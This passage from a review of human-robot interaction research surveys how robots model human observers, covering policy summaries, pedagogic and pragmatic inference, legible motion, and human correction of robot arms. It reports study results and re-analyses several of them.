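They then changed the program so that, once further examples would barely raise the modelled observer's belief, it added examples of any strategy it had not yet shown. Another group saw one random situation for each of the eight strategies, including those that don't involve the other vehicle. The two new groups had 53 usable participants in total.

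People did best when the program combined the approximate model with coverage of every strategy. They significantly outperformed the group that had seen eight random situations (p = .049), but people who saw random examples with coverage did not (p = .159). Huang and colleagues conclude that the model and coverage are both useful. The evidence for this is thin, because the .049 result would not be significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, and the two p-values do not show that the coverage groups differed from each other. The overall effect of coverage was also marginal (p = .07).

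Covering every strategy is still a sensible precaution, since it takes only a few more examples and addresses a mistake that people made. But someone must first sort the robot's behaviour into strategies, which is easy for merging ahead or behind and harder for an arm that moves around a cluttered kitchen.

The mistake is also a reason to doubt the observer model. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may partly copy what they have seen instead of inferring an objective, or may guess the car's strategy before its exact path.

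### Copying the robot or inferring its objective

In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) directly compared two ways a person might use a policy summary, a small set of situations that each show what an agent would do, to predict the rest of the agent's behaviour. An observer who imitates looks for situations in the summary similar to the new one and predicts the same action. The other kind of observer uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer the agent's rewards, then works out what an agent with those rewards would do.

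The two observers need different examples. For the imitator, the program repeatedly added the situation that most reduced the errors in the remaining situations. For the observer who infers rewards, it looked for short sequences of actions that together ruled out as many wrong reward functions as possible.

Lage and colleagues ran simulations in three settings. The first was a nine-by-nine grid of tiles in five colours, each worth a different reward. The second was a small Pac-Man maze with one piece of food and one ghost. In the third, an agent treated simulated HIV patients by switching two drugs on or off according to six medical measurements. Each summary contained 12 situations for Pac-Man and 24 for the other settings.

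With suitable summaries, the imitator was more accurate for Pac-Man and HIV treatment, and the observer that inferred rewards was more accurate on the grid. Each observer generally reconstructed the agent's behaviour best from a summary built for its own method, though in two cases a mismatched summary did about as well on at least one measure.

*Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper, suggests that a robot can sometimes choose a summary that is useful even if it has misjudged how the observer learns. Some summaries for Pac-Man and HIV treatment remained fairly useful to observers they weren't designed for, though none did on the grid. For example, Pac-Man summaries made of two-step sequences helped the imitator more than those made of longer ones.

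To find out how people reason, Lage and colleagues recruited 147 participants through Mechanical Turk. Each saw one summary, for either the grid or HIV treatment, and predicted the agent's action in nine new situations. The researchers disguised the disease, drugs and measurements so that medical knowledge would not help. The table compares people's accuracy with that of the simulated observers on the same nine situations. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25 for HIV treatment and 0.20 for the grid.

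| Task | Summary built for | Simulated imitator | Simulated observer who infers rewards | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | imitation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| HIV treatment | inferring rewards | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Grid | imitation | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Grid | inferring rewards | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

Afterwards, participants described how they had made their predictions. For HIV treatment, 78% described some form of imitation, such as looking for similar test results, and only one person described inferring what the treatment was for. People did significantly better with the summary built for imitation (p < .001), as the simulations predicted.

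On the grid, 27% of people described inferring rewards and 15% described imitation. The other answers were too vague to classify. The kind of summary made no significant difference to accuracy, even among people who described inferring rewards. But those people were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described imitation (p < .001). Some may have described inferring rewards because they had already understood the agent, so the gap does not prove that this method made people more accurate.

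A mismatch probably matters less than the nine HIV situations suggest. Over all the situations outside the summary, the simulated imitator scored 0.89 with the right summary and 0.76 with the wrong one, a much smaller gap than in the table. Also, the summary for imitation showed separate situations, while the other showed sequences of three, which may have been harder to read.

People also used features that neither model included. On the grid, some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that it went by colour. Others compared the shapes of the bar charts of medical measurements. An observer model can therefore be right about how people reason and still fail because it leaves out the features they use.

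Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught people how two simulated robots behaved in small grids and also asked them to explain their reasoning. One robot delivered a package while avoiding tiles that carried a penalty, and the other could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for moving. Two coders sorted 363 written explanations from 25 participants. Fifteen participants mostly reasoned about rewards and penalties, and only two mostly copied earlier examples. The rest mainly restated the task, commented on their own confusion or confidence, or fitted no category.

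People who reasoned about rewards did better than most of the others at predicting the robots' actions. Narayan takes this as support for modelling people with inverse reinforcement learning. The result supports that choice for simple grids, where Lage and colleagues had also found more inference than imitation, but it is little evidence about tasks like HIV treatment, in which people would first have to learn what each action does. Asking for an explanation at every test may also have encouraged people to look for reasons.

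### Examples for one person

Two people who reason in the same way may still need different examples if they start with different beliefs. Suppose a delivery robot receives a penalty of 1 for each action and 3 for crossing a patch of mud. People first see it take two extra actions to avoid some mud, so they learn that the mud penalty is at least 2. They may now expect it to avoid mud however long the detour. A good second example would show the robot crossing mud when a detour would take four extra actions, so that they learn the penalty is at most 4. This example would teach less to someone who already thought the penalty was small.

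In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) use a program that samples weights a person might still believe in and works out what route each would lead them to expect. It then shows the example that rules out the most remaining possibilities. The older method compares the robot's route with routes that differ from it by a single action, which the person may never have considered.

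In a study with 216 people, the new method made no significant difference overall. It raised accuracy on hard tests from 37% to 44% but lowered it on easy ones from 90% to 83%, and people found that learning took more effort. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first examples differed too much from what people expected. The program also assumed that everyone started with the same beliefs and learned from every example as intended.

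A robot can check those assumptions by testing people as it teaches them. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024), the program estimates what a particular learner believes by keeping many possible sets of weights. After each example, it treats the sets that don't fit the example as less likely. When the learner predicts a route wrongly, the program shifts its estimate toward weights that would explain the mistake, then chooses another example and another test to correct the learner.

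The researchers recruited 206 people online and compared three ways of teaching. One group saw only examples, a second also took tests and saw the right answers, and a third received extra examples and tests aimed at their own mistakes. The median number of examples and tests was the same in every group. The researchers measured regret, which is how much worse a person's predicted route was for the robot than the robot's actual route. Regret averaged 0.42 with examples alone, 0.29 with tests and answers, and 0.24 with the full method.

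The full method's 43% advantage over examples alone was significant (p = .027), but the middle group did not differ reliably from either of the others. That group showed about seven-tenths of the improvement without any teaching aimed at individual mistakes. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the full method works, but it doesn't show that modeling each learner is the reason. Most of the benefit came from the harder of the two tasks. People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ between the groups.

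Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, tested personalization more directly. Their program starts with a list of complete policies that the person might believe the robot follows, rather than assuming that people infer rewards. It uses short quizzes to estimate how strongly the person believes in each policy, then chooses the examples that should most increase belief in the true one. Because people may misunderstand an example, it discounts the example's expected effect according to the share of quiz questions the person has answered correctly.

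Estimating people's beliefs turned out to be hard. In a first study, the researchers gave 33 people a verbal description of what a simulated robot would do, then had the program guess from 12 answers which policy each person had been told about. It picked the right policy for 12 people in a rescue task and only 2 in a navigation task, although it often picked a very similar one. Part of the problem was that only about half of the participants' answers in the navigation task matched the description, which also shows how little the verbal summary had told them.

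The second study involved 30 university students. After learning how a robot behaved, they heard that a software update might have changed it. Everyone then saw six new examples and answered quiz questions, but the program used the answers to choose examples for only half of the students. When asked about the robot's priorities, those students scored 86% in the navigation task and 88% in the rescue task, compared with 71% and 77% for the others. Both groups took quizzes, so the quizzes cannot explain the difference. But each group had only 15 students, and Qian and colleagues call the improvement significant without reporting a statistical test.

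A simpler option is to target mistakes that many people make. Narayan took common wrong answers from the 2024 teaching study and asked new participants to explain and correct them. Thirty-nine people took part, and 30 returned a day or so later for a second test. Neither the first test nor the second showed a significant difference among this method, ordinary tests, and tests that also asked people to explain their answers. Narayan estimates that a proper comparison would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

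Other recent work has extended the method of choosing examples without yet testing it on people. In a paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein adapt observer-aware planning to this problem. Their planner favours actions that are likely under the robot's true rewards but unlikely under the rewards the user currently believes in:

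P(action | true rewards) / average P(action | rewards the user may believe in)

An action the user already expects scores about 1, and a surprising but characteristic one scores higher. In a toy grid with three goals, examples chosen using this score gave a simulated user a more accurate picture of the rewards. The simulated user was a Bayesian observer of the kind the planner assumed, so the result doesn't show what happens when someone imitates the examples instead of inferring the rewards.

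All these methods also assume that the robot's objective is settled. A robot that is still learning what people want may need to show them where it is unsure. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compares ways for a real robot arm to do this before it asks for more demonstrations. The arm can act out what it has learned, so that the person sees its mistakes, or it can name the features whose importance it has not yet learned. The researchers measure how much the arm learns from the later demonstrations, rather than how well people can predict what it will do.

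## Observers who think they are being shown something

When a robot arm swings right to signal that it is reaching for the right-hand object, its model assumes that the observer thinks it is only reaching. But the robot chose the swing for its effect on the observer, so the modeled observer is wrong about why the arm swings right.

Persiani and Hellström describe legible planning as second-order reasoning, in which the robot considers what goal the observer thinks it has. A person who has worked with the robot for a while may reason one level further and realise that it moves this way to be understood. People also reason this way about each other. Dragan points out that a gymnastics coach demonstrates a move differently from how they would perform it at the Olympics, and a pupil who knows this can learn more from the coach's exaggerations.

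### Levels of reasoning

A literal actor simply pursues its goal, and a literal observer assumes that the actor is doing so. A pedagogic actor, such as a legible robot, chooses its behaviour to inform a literal observer. A pragmatic observer assumes that the actor is pedagogic and interprets its behaviour accordingly. The series could continue with an actor that plans for a pragmatic observer, and so on.

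*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives an example in which a robot watches a person walk to a destination. The person is showing the robot whether it may walk on the grass, and the robot already knows that the pavement is allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass, because only that route shows that the grass is allowed.

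A robot initially thinks the grass is equally likely to be forbidden or allowed, and then sees a person take the pavement. A literal robot assumes the person would always take the pavement if the grass were forbidden and would take it half the time if the grass were allowed, so it assigns a probability of 2/3 to the grass being forbidden. A pragmatic robot is certain that the grass is forbidden, because it assumes that a person who wanted to show that the grass was allowed would have walked on it. The pragmatic robot infers too much if the person was literal, and the literal robot infers too little if the person was pedagogic.

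To compare these errors, suppose the grass is allowed half the time and the pair's penalty is the square of the probability the observer gives to the wrong answer. This penalty is invented for illustration.

| Actor | Observer | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 0.25 |

The pragmatic observer does best with a pedagogic actor and worst with a literal one, because whenever a literal actor happens to take the pavement across from permitted grass, the observer is completely sure of a wrong answer.

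### Showing and doing

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested whether people really behave differently when they want to be understood. Their model of a person who is showing resembles the one for legible motion:

P(path | goal, when showing) ∝ P(goal | path, for a literal observer)^α

The larger α is, the more consistently the person picks the most informative path. The formula does not penalize length, so when extra steps have little downside, the model predicts that people will loop back to repeat an informative move. Ho and colleagues considered only paths that were below a maximum length and that someone just doing the task would take with more than a minimum probability. This limits how strange a demonstration can be, much as β limits how much a robot exaggerates.

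In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a small grid with three marked goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others earned one based on how well a partner who saw their path would do. Two of the goals could be reached either by a route that started out like a route to another goal or by a clearer route that did not. People who were showing their path to a partner chose the clearer route more often, averaging 1.82 times out of 3 against 1.05 for people who were only doing the task (p < .001), even though the partner would see the whole path, including the goal at its end. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but people who were showing their path swerved on the way more often (p = .03).

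The second experiment had 58 usable participants and concerned rewards instead of destinations. People crossed a grid to a yellow tile. The grid also had tiles in three other colours, and each colour was either safe or lost them two points. Both groups knew which colours were safe. The showing group also knew that another person would watch them and then cross a different grid, and that they would share in that person's winnings. The showing group made detours over safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and revisited tiles more often (1.38 times on average, against 0.10). They won about as many points as the other group.

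Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which assumes that the actor is just doing the task. The program learned the rewards better from people who were showing the task than from people who were just doing it. An observer can therefore learn more from an actor who is teaching, even if it does not recognize the teaching.

### Which mismatch costs more

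Milli and Dragan asked whether a robot that doesn't know which kind of person it is watching should be literal or pragmatic. They proved that the order of the four pairs in the grass example holds far more generally. Write H0 for the literal actor and H1 for the pedagogic one, R0 for the literal observer and R1 for the pragmatic one, and U for the payoff that actor and observer share. Then

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

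The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. R1 is by definition the best response to H1, so no other observer, including R0, does better with a pedagogic actor.
2. H1 is by definition at least as good as H0 when the observer is R0.
3. R0 is the best response to H0, so R1 cannot do better with a literal actor.

A literal observer who misjudges a pedagogic actor never does worse than a pragmatic observer who misjudges a literal one, whether performance is measured by the accuracy of the inference or by success at a later task. This result requires the observer to respond optimally, but the actor only has to improve on literal behaviour, so it allows for human imperfection.

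### The same ranking with the robot as actor

If the robot is the actor and the person is the observer, Milli and Dragan's inequalities have a consequence for legible motion that their paper does not draw. In this case, H1 is an ordinary legible robot, which plans for a literal observer, and H0 is a robot that just does its task.

A legible robot does at least as well as one that is not legible, whether the person watching is literal or pragmatic. For a literal person, this follows from the middle inequality, U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0). For a pragmatic person, it follows from the two ends of the chain, which give U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H0, R1). In the grass example, a legible actor lowers the penalty from 0.17 to 0.06 with a literal observer and from 0.25 to zero with a pragmatic one. A robot that models its observer as literal therefore has some protection if people realize that it is choosing its motion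 to show them its goal.

A robot that assumes a pragmatic observer (H2) has no such guarantee. The same argument one level up gives U(H2, R1) ≥ U(H1, R1), so H2 does at least as well as H1 if the observer is pragmatic. The inequalities do not cover H2 with a literal observer.

The earlier example of a table with two objects shows what can go wrong. Suppose the robot's model assumes the person has learned that the robot bends right for the right-hand object. When its goal is the left-hand object, the robot may then go straight, since the missing bend should be enough to indicate the goal. A pragmatic observer would infer this, but a literal observer, halfway along the straight path, would assign the left-hand object a probability of only 0.61, compared with 0.70 if the robot had bent slightly left.

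Even for H1, the guarantee depends on three conditions that often fail in practice.

The robot and the person must share a payoff. This rules out deception, and cases where the robot's owner is worse off with every detour while the person watching only wants to know where the arm is going.

The observer must respond as well as possible to the actor they have in mind. A literal observer has to know how the robot would move if it were just doing its task, but people had five different ideas of how HERB would move. A pragmatic observer has to know how the robot signals. Someone who suspects a message but misreads it is not R1, and could do worse with a legible robot than with an ordinary one.

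If the robot's model of the literal observer is wrong, its changes to the motion may not be improvements. The simulated arm that ignored the viewpoint seems to have led most of its viewers to the wrong bottle. An error in the modeled cost function, candidate goals or viewpoint can make the middle inequality fail, along with everything that depends on it.

### What a pragmatic observer gains and risks

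The theorem ranks the four pairs but does not give the size of the gaps between them. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) had found that the gap between the two well-matched pairs could be very large. In their simulated kitchen, a person wants to make soup, but the robot starts out believing that the person wants salad. The person waits instead of adding spinach. The literal robot learns too little from this to change its belief, while the pragmatic robot infers that the person wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach.

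With four possible recipes and a fairly rational simulated person, the pragmatic robot and a pedagogic person cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal robot and a literal person. When the person's choices were much noisier, these rates fell to 29% and 24%. Every robot was paired with the kind of person it expected, so the tests don't measure how much a mismatch would lower the success rate.

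Fisac and colleagues also acknowledge that an actor and observer could use any of several conventions. If a person presses a blue button to ask for a blue object, a robot can learn to fetch the blue one. The pair would do equally well if both used the blue button for red objects. People usually settle on the obvious convention. A robot that assumes a pragmatic observer has to settle on the same convention as the person.

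Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, answer Milli and Dragan with a building task in which a literal robot cannot be corrected. Two blocks are already stacked. The person places a third block, and the robot places a fourth. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall one needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

A literal robot that sees the person put a block at the side gives the wide shape a probability of at most

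2b / (1 + b)

where b is the probability it gave that shape beforehand. The limit comes from the fact that a person who wants the tall shape would also place a block at the side half the time. If b is below one third, the robot's belief in the wide shape stays below one half, and it builds the tall one whatever the person does. A pragmatic robot expects a person who wants the tall shape to start on top, to avoid misunderstanding, so it takes a block at the side as a certain sign of the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that whenever each goal has a distinct signal of this kind that costs nothing to give, one round of pedagogic and pragmatic reasoning is enough to find the best joint strategy.

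They argue that pragmatic robots respond more to what people do "regardless of modeling accuracy". That is true in this task, but a robot that responds more is not necessarily right more often. Suppose the person wants the wide shape 20% of the time and the robot knows this. With a literal person, the literal robot always builds the tall shape and is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic robot always gets the wide shape right but misreads half of the requests for the tall one, so it is right only 60% of the time. With a pedagogic person, the pragmatic robot is always right, while the literal robot is still right only 80% of the time. These figures follow the order in the theorem. The pragmatic robot gives people a way to get either shape, though they have to know how to use it. This may matter more than average accuracy when the rarer request is very important. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac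 tested their method only in simulation.

Milli and Dragan used real people's behaviour from the second experiment in *Showing versus Doing*. A program used each person's path across the coloured grid to infer which of the eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours was the true one. Milli and Dragan took their models of the literal and pedagogic person, with the settings that best matched the demonstrations, from Ho, Littman and colleagues' 2018 follow-up to the original experiments, *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*.

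As the theorem predicts, a pragmatic program watching people who were only doing the task was significantly less accurate than a literal program watching people who were showing it. But the literal program was also slightly, though not significantly, more accurate than the pragmatic one with people who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated pedagogic actors, the pragmatic program was more accurate, so its failure to do better with real teachers was due to the difference between them and the model.

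Some of those teachers may not have been teaching much. The pedagogic model described only 70.0% of them better than the literal model did, while the literal model was the better description of 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with 70% pedagogic and 30% literal actors, the pragmatic program's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, but stayed above the literal program's, which hardly changed. The mixture explains part of the result with real people, and Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to differences they have not identified. The data come from about thirty people in each group and a single grid, so they justify caution about pragmatic observers more than a general conclusion about them.

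### Predicting the movement and inferring the goal

Giving the observer a better model of the actor does not always make its inferences more accurate. Milli and Dragan tested a model in which a person sometimes acts pedagogically and sometimes literally. It predicted people's moves far better than a purely pedagogical or purely literal model, but the program that used it inferred the rewards no more accurately.

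They explain how this can happen with a small example of nine items, which can be written as nine reaches for a red or a green object. Models A and B agree about reaches for red and differ about reaches for green.

| | Bend left | Straight | Bend right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches for red in the data | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reaches for green in the data | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Probability for red, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
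| Probability for green, model A | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Probability for green, model B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the observed frequencies exactly and makes the nine movements four times as probable as model B does, but an observer who starts out thinking red and green equally likely infers the goals better with model B. A bend identifies the goal with certainty under both models, so only the three straight reaches affect the comparison. One of these was for red and two were for green. Model A gives each true goal a probability of 1/2, so the product of the three is 1/8, or 0.125. Model B gives red 1/3 and green 2/3, so the product is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.148.

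The paper prints this last product with an extra factor of 2/3, which would make it 0.099 and reverse the result. With the nine items as listed, the conclusion holds.

Model B infers the goal better only because its error offsets an error in the observer's starting belief. The observer began by treating the goals as equally likely, but green was the goal in six of the nine reaches. With the right starting belief, model A would also give green a probability of 2/3 after a straight reach, and model B would lose its advantage. Even with the right starting belief, though, a model can predict motion better without inferring goals better. It may predict very well how an arm speeds up and slows down in every reach, but this doesn't help inference, which depends only on how the probability of a motion differs between goals.

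An observer model for legible motion that learns the expected cost C from demonstrations may closely match new demonstrations and still fail to predict what people will infer. Researchers therefore have to compare the model with people's guesses. This is also a reason to train on such guesses, as *SLOT-V* proposes.

Despite this example, accuracy in predicting people's guesses still matters. A robot also should not choose the observer model that is best at recovering its true goal. If the modelled observer infers the goal more easily than the real one does, the robot will act as if it has already been understood, as happened with Huang and colleagues' exact observer.

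### When people expect a message

Whether this matters for a robot depends on what observers think the robot is doing. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) showed new participants the paths from the coloured grid and asked them to judge which colours were safe. They told only some of the participants that the person on the grid was communicating. Watching someone who was actually trying to communicate multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.5 (p < .001), and being told to expect communication multiplied them by about 1.14 (p < .05).

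The theorem predicts that expecting a message should make people less accurate when the actor is only doing the task. Ho and colleagues found no sign of this, as the effect of the instruction did not differ reliably between the two kinds of path (p = .52). The participants who were told nothing may have suspected a message anyway, and those who were told may have paid closer attention. The two groups may therefore not have matched the purely literal and purely pragmatic observers in the theory.

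People may also be unsure whether they are being shown something. Ho and colleagues modelled an observer who infers both which colours are safe and whether the actor means to communicate. Given the real paths, the model rated people who were showing as more likely to mean to communicate than people who were not.

*Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 60 people placed identical-looking keys on trays in a simple maze to help another person work out which door each key opened. Another 50 people saw the most common arrangements and judged what the keys were for. A model of a designer who wants to be informative matched the placements closely (r = 0.954), while a model of a designer who only wants to save walking did not (r = 0.316). The gap was much smaller for the second group's judgments, where a literal model based on distance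 reached r = 0.906 and a pragmatic model reached r = 0.949.

A literal model may therefore be a fair approximation of an observer even when the actor is plainly trying to help. It fails when distance doesn't settle the answer. In one layout, a key was about equally far from two doors, and the literal model rated both doors about equally likely, but people were about 90% sure which one the key opened. In another layout, people seem to have reasoned that a helpful designer who meant the first door would have used a different tray. H2 would depend on this kind of inference from a missing signal. However, the participants knew that another person had arranged the room for their benefit.

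Without a hint that a movement is meant to communicate, people have to decide from the movement itself. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) showed people a moving dot that stood for someone walking and asked whether the walker was trying to communicate with an observer overhead. The further a path departed from the shortest one, the more communicative people found it (r = 0.80), and repeating a movement raised the ratings further. When borders in the scene could explain the same detours, the average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99 out of 7. People also found inefficient paths that kept to one direction less communicative than the study's model predicted, probably because such paths begin like an ordinary approach to something.

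A legible reach wastes some effort but heads for a real object from the start, so people will probably see a reach with a modest swing as an ordinary one, as the literal observer model assumes. A robot that lifts a block off a tower and puts it back, as MacNally and colleagues' planner may have it do, is more likely to look as if it is signalling.

People seem to draw pragmatic conclusions only from behaviour they think somebody intended as communication. In the word-learning experiments of *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* (2025), listeners drew much the same inferences from gestures as from words, but did not draw them when the movements before the words were not part of an intentional message.

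None of these experiments used a robot, and people may be slower to attribute such intentions to a machine. In Dragan and colleagues' bottle-grabbing game, for example, some players thought the robot's arm had to move as it did. A person who thinks the arm's mechanics caused a swing will not look for a message in it, however often the robot repeats it.

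## When people act on what they infer

In most experiments so far, people watched a movement and then named the goal. In shared work they act on what they infer, so a robot with a wrong observer model can waste its partner's time or lead them to do the wrong job. The partner's actions are also evidence of what they inferred. If they fetch the wrong part, the robot can tell that its movement probably misled them, however legible it had calculated the movement to be.

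### Filling tea orders together

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) asked 18 people to fill tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup while the person gathered the matching ingredients, so people had to work out which cup the arm was reaching for before they could start. Each person filled four orders with each of three kinds of motion. The researchers mainly analysed the third order, in which the cups stood close together and far from the robot.

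The 2013 method produced two of the motions, one predictable and one legible. The third, called functional motion, came from a standard planner that searches at random for any route without collisions. The researchers generated several functional routes and used the one with the lowest legibility score, so the comparison shows a bad case of functional motion rather than a typical one. All three motions took the same time.

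Coordination time was the time from the start of the robot's movement until the person named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients. It was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = .01), and longest with functional motion. In the first order, where the cups stood far apart, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion, as we would expect from the observer model.

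However, people did not finish the whole task significantly sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = .27). In the videos, some people who had picked the right cup early looked back at the robot to check, which slowed them down. The test may also have missed a real reduction in time. Fifteen of the 18 people finished sooner with legible motion, which would give a p-value of about .008 on a simple sign test. The degrees of freedom in the published analysis suggest that it treated the 54 trials as if they came from 54 different people, which makes such a consistent difference harder to detect.

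Twelve of the 18 people preferred the legible motion. But ratings of fluency, trust and capability did not differ reliably between legible and predictable motion, and people felt equally safe with both. More extroverted people were less likely to prefer the legible motion (r = −.49, p = .04), although extroversion had no clear relation to how much time it saved them. With so few people and so many measures, this correlation may be due to chance. One person liked the functional motion best. Several others saw a purpose in its wandering and thought the robot was searching for a cup or had "tricked" them.

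Working with the robot also seems to have changed what people thought they had expected. They tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable than the predictable one, and some wrongly said that the direct reach had started toward the other cup. In an online follow-up, 16 people imagined the reach before watching the videos and did not have to infer a goal. About 70% of their choices favoured the predictable motion. This evidence is modest, since the printed p-value of .0251 matches a one-sided test on 22 of 32 answers. Still, if a robot asks its partner after a job whether it moved as expected, the answer may reflect how easy the robot was to work with rather than the expected cost C.

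### Correcting a robot's mistakes

People may also supervise a robot and step in when it is about to go wrong. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists three assumptions behind robots that learn from such corrections: people correct the robot only when it strays significantly from the task, they can tell accurately whether a correction is necessary, and they balance precision against physical effort. The first two depend on people inferring where the robot is going.

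Sixty people each supervised an arm through 64 trials, in which it had to place coloured shapes in holes of the same colour. They could push the arm elsewhere at any time. Half had a competent robot, which would have succeeded without help in 75% of trials, and the rest had an incompetent one, which would have succeeded in 25%. Within each half, ten people saw legible motion, ten saw predictable motion, and ten saw illegible motion that started toward the wrong places. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them, although it was following a fixed plan.

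People stepped in sooner with the competent robot. When it moved legibly, they corrected it after 13.6 seconds on average, with 16% of its path left, compared with 14.8 seconds and 4% for the incompetent robot. The pattern was similar when the robots moved predictably. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the competent robot and wait. They suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

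Legible motion had no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether the robot would fail, and the researchers found no evidence that it led to earlier corrections. With ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The task may also have limited how much legible motion could help. In half of the failures, the robot would have missed the holes and put the shape down near the right one, and a swing that shows which hole the robot is aiming for does not reveal that it will miss.

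Wang and colleagues also report that people missed more of the necessary corrections with the incompetent robot and made more unnecessary ones with the competent robot. The labels in these two results are probably swapped.

| Measure, as the paper labels it | Incompetent robot | Competent robot | What it probably is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% | Share of uncorrected trials that were failures |
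| Share of uncorrected trials that were failures | 4.1% | 7.1% | Share of failures that people did not correct |
| Share of successes that people corrected | 2.0% | 9.8% | Share of corrections that were needless |

The labels do not match the study's counts. The incompetent robot would have failed in 1,440 trials and succeeded in 480. If people had missed 11.3% of the failures and corrected 2.0% of the successes, they would have made about 1,290 corrections, but the analysis covers 1,411. If they instead missed 4.1% of the failures, they corrected about 1,381, and the other 30 corrections were unnecessary. Those 30 are 2.1% of all corrections, close to the reported 2.0%. The figures for missed corrections with the competent robot, and those for later trials alone, are also consistent with swapped labels.

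If so, people missed a slightly larger share of the competent robot's failures, as the researchers had originally predicted. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers left out the first eight trials. People interrupted about 6% of the successful trials with each robot, so the competent robot received more needless corrections mostly because it had more successes to interrupt.

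### How a misread movement becomes a wrong lesson

A robot that learns from corrections can detect whether a person stepped in, but not whether the trial would otherwise have failed, so it has to estimate how likely it was to be wrong when the person didn't step in. With the labels swapped back, about 11% of the trials that people let pass with the incompetent robot were failures, compared with 3% for the competent one. An incompetent robot that took every uncorrected trial as approval would therefore learn a mistake from about one in nine of them. These counts suggest that silence is less reliable approval when the robot is incompetent, whereas Wang and colleagues advise treating it as less reliable when the robot is highly competent.

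Suppose the arm is carrying a red shape and swings wide to show it is heading for the red hole. A person who expects a different kind of movement thinks it is going for the blue hole and pushes it back. The robot's plan was right, but its learning program treats the push as evidence against it. The program may infer that the person wants another hole, or that they dislike wide swings. In the second case, the robot will move more directly next time, which may make its goal even less clear.

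A missing correction can mislead the robot too. If the arm is mistakenly heading for the blue hole and the person thinks it is heading for the red one, they let it continue, and the program records the blue hole as correct. Wang and colleagues consider this error more harmful than a needless correction, which at least guides the arm to the right place. They recommend giving less weight to the path before a correction, especially if the robot is incompetent. This would reduce the effect of a needless correction, but it can't help when a correction is missing, because there is no corrected path to learn from.

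Before treating silence as approval, the robot could also use its observer model to calculate what the person had probably inferred by then. If the modelled belief in the robot's goal was still close to 0.5, the person may not have known there was anything to correct. This works only if the observer model is roughly right, since a robot that overestimates how clear it has been will also overestimate how much people approve.

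The robot also can't judge how precise a correction is by how hard the person pushes. Learning programs often treat corrections that take more effort as more precise, but the correlation between effort and precision was at most 0.18 in all six groups. It was 0.01 with an incompetent robot that moved legibly.

### Showing users what the robot thinks they want

The joystick-controlled arm in *Legible Shared Autonomy* has to interpret a person's actions and signal what it has inferred at the same time. It uses one model for both jobs, which describes how a user who wanted a given object would move the joystick:

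P(action | goal) ∝ exp(k × (progress toward the goal − w × effort))

Here k is a rationality parameter and w sets how much users are assumed to mind the effort. Thirty times a second, the robot goes through these steps:

1. It updates its belief in each goal by Bayes' rule, using the user's latest action.
2. It chooses the direction that best combines legibility with closeness to the most probable goal.
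3. It blends its chosen action with the user's. The user's share of control starts at 60% and can fall to 20% as the robot becomes more confident and gets closer. If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely.

The legibility score in step 2 is the log ratio introduced earlier, which compares the inferred goal with its strongest alternative. With this model of the user, the effort is the same whichever goal the action serves, so it cancels. What remains, apart from a term that rescales the probabilities, is

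k × (progress toward the inferred goal − progress toward the alternative)

In the researchers' simulation, the two goals were about two degrees apart as seen from the start, so a step straight toward one makes almost equal progress toward both. Turning the step 30 degrees away from the other goal reduces progress toward the intended goal by 13%, but makes the difference in progress toward the two goals about 30 times as large.

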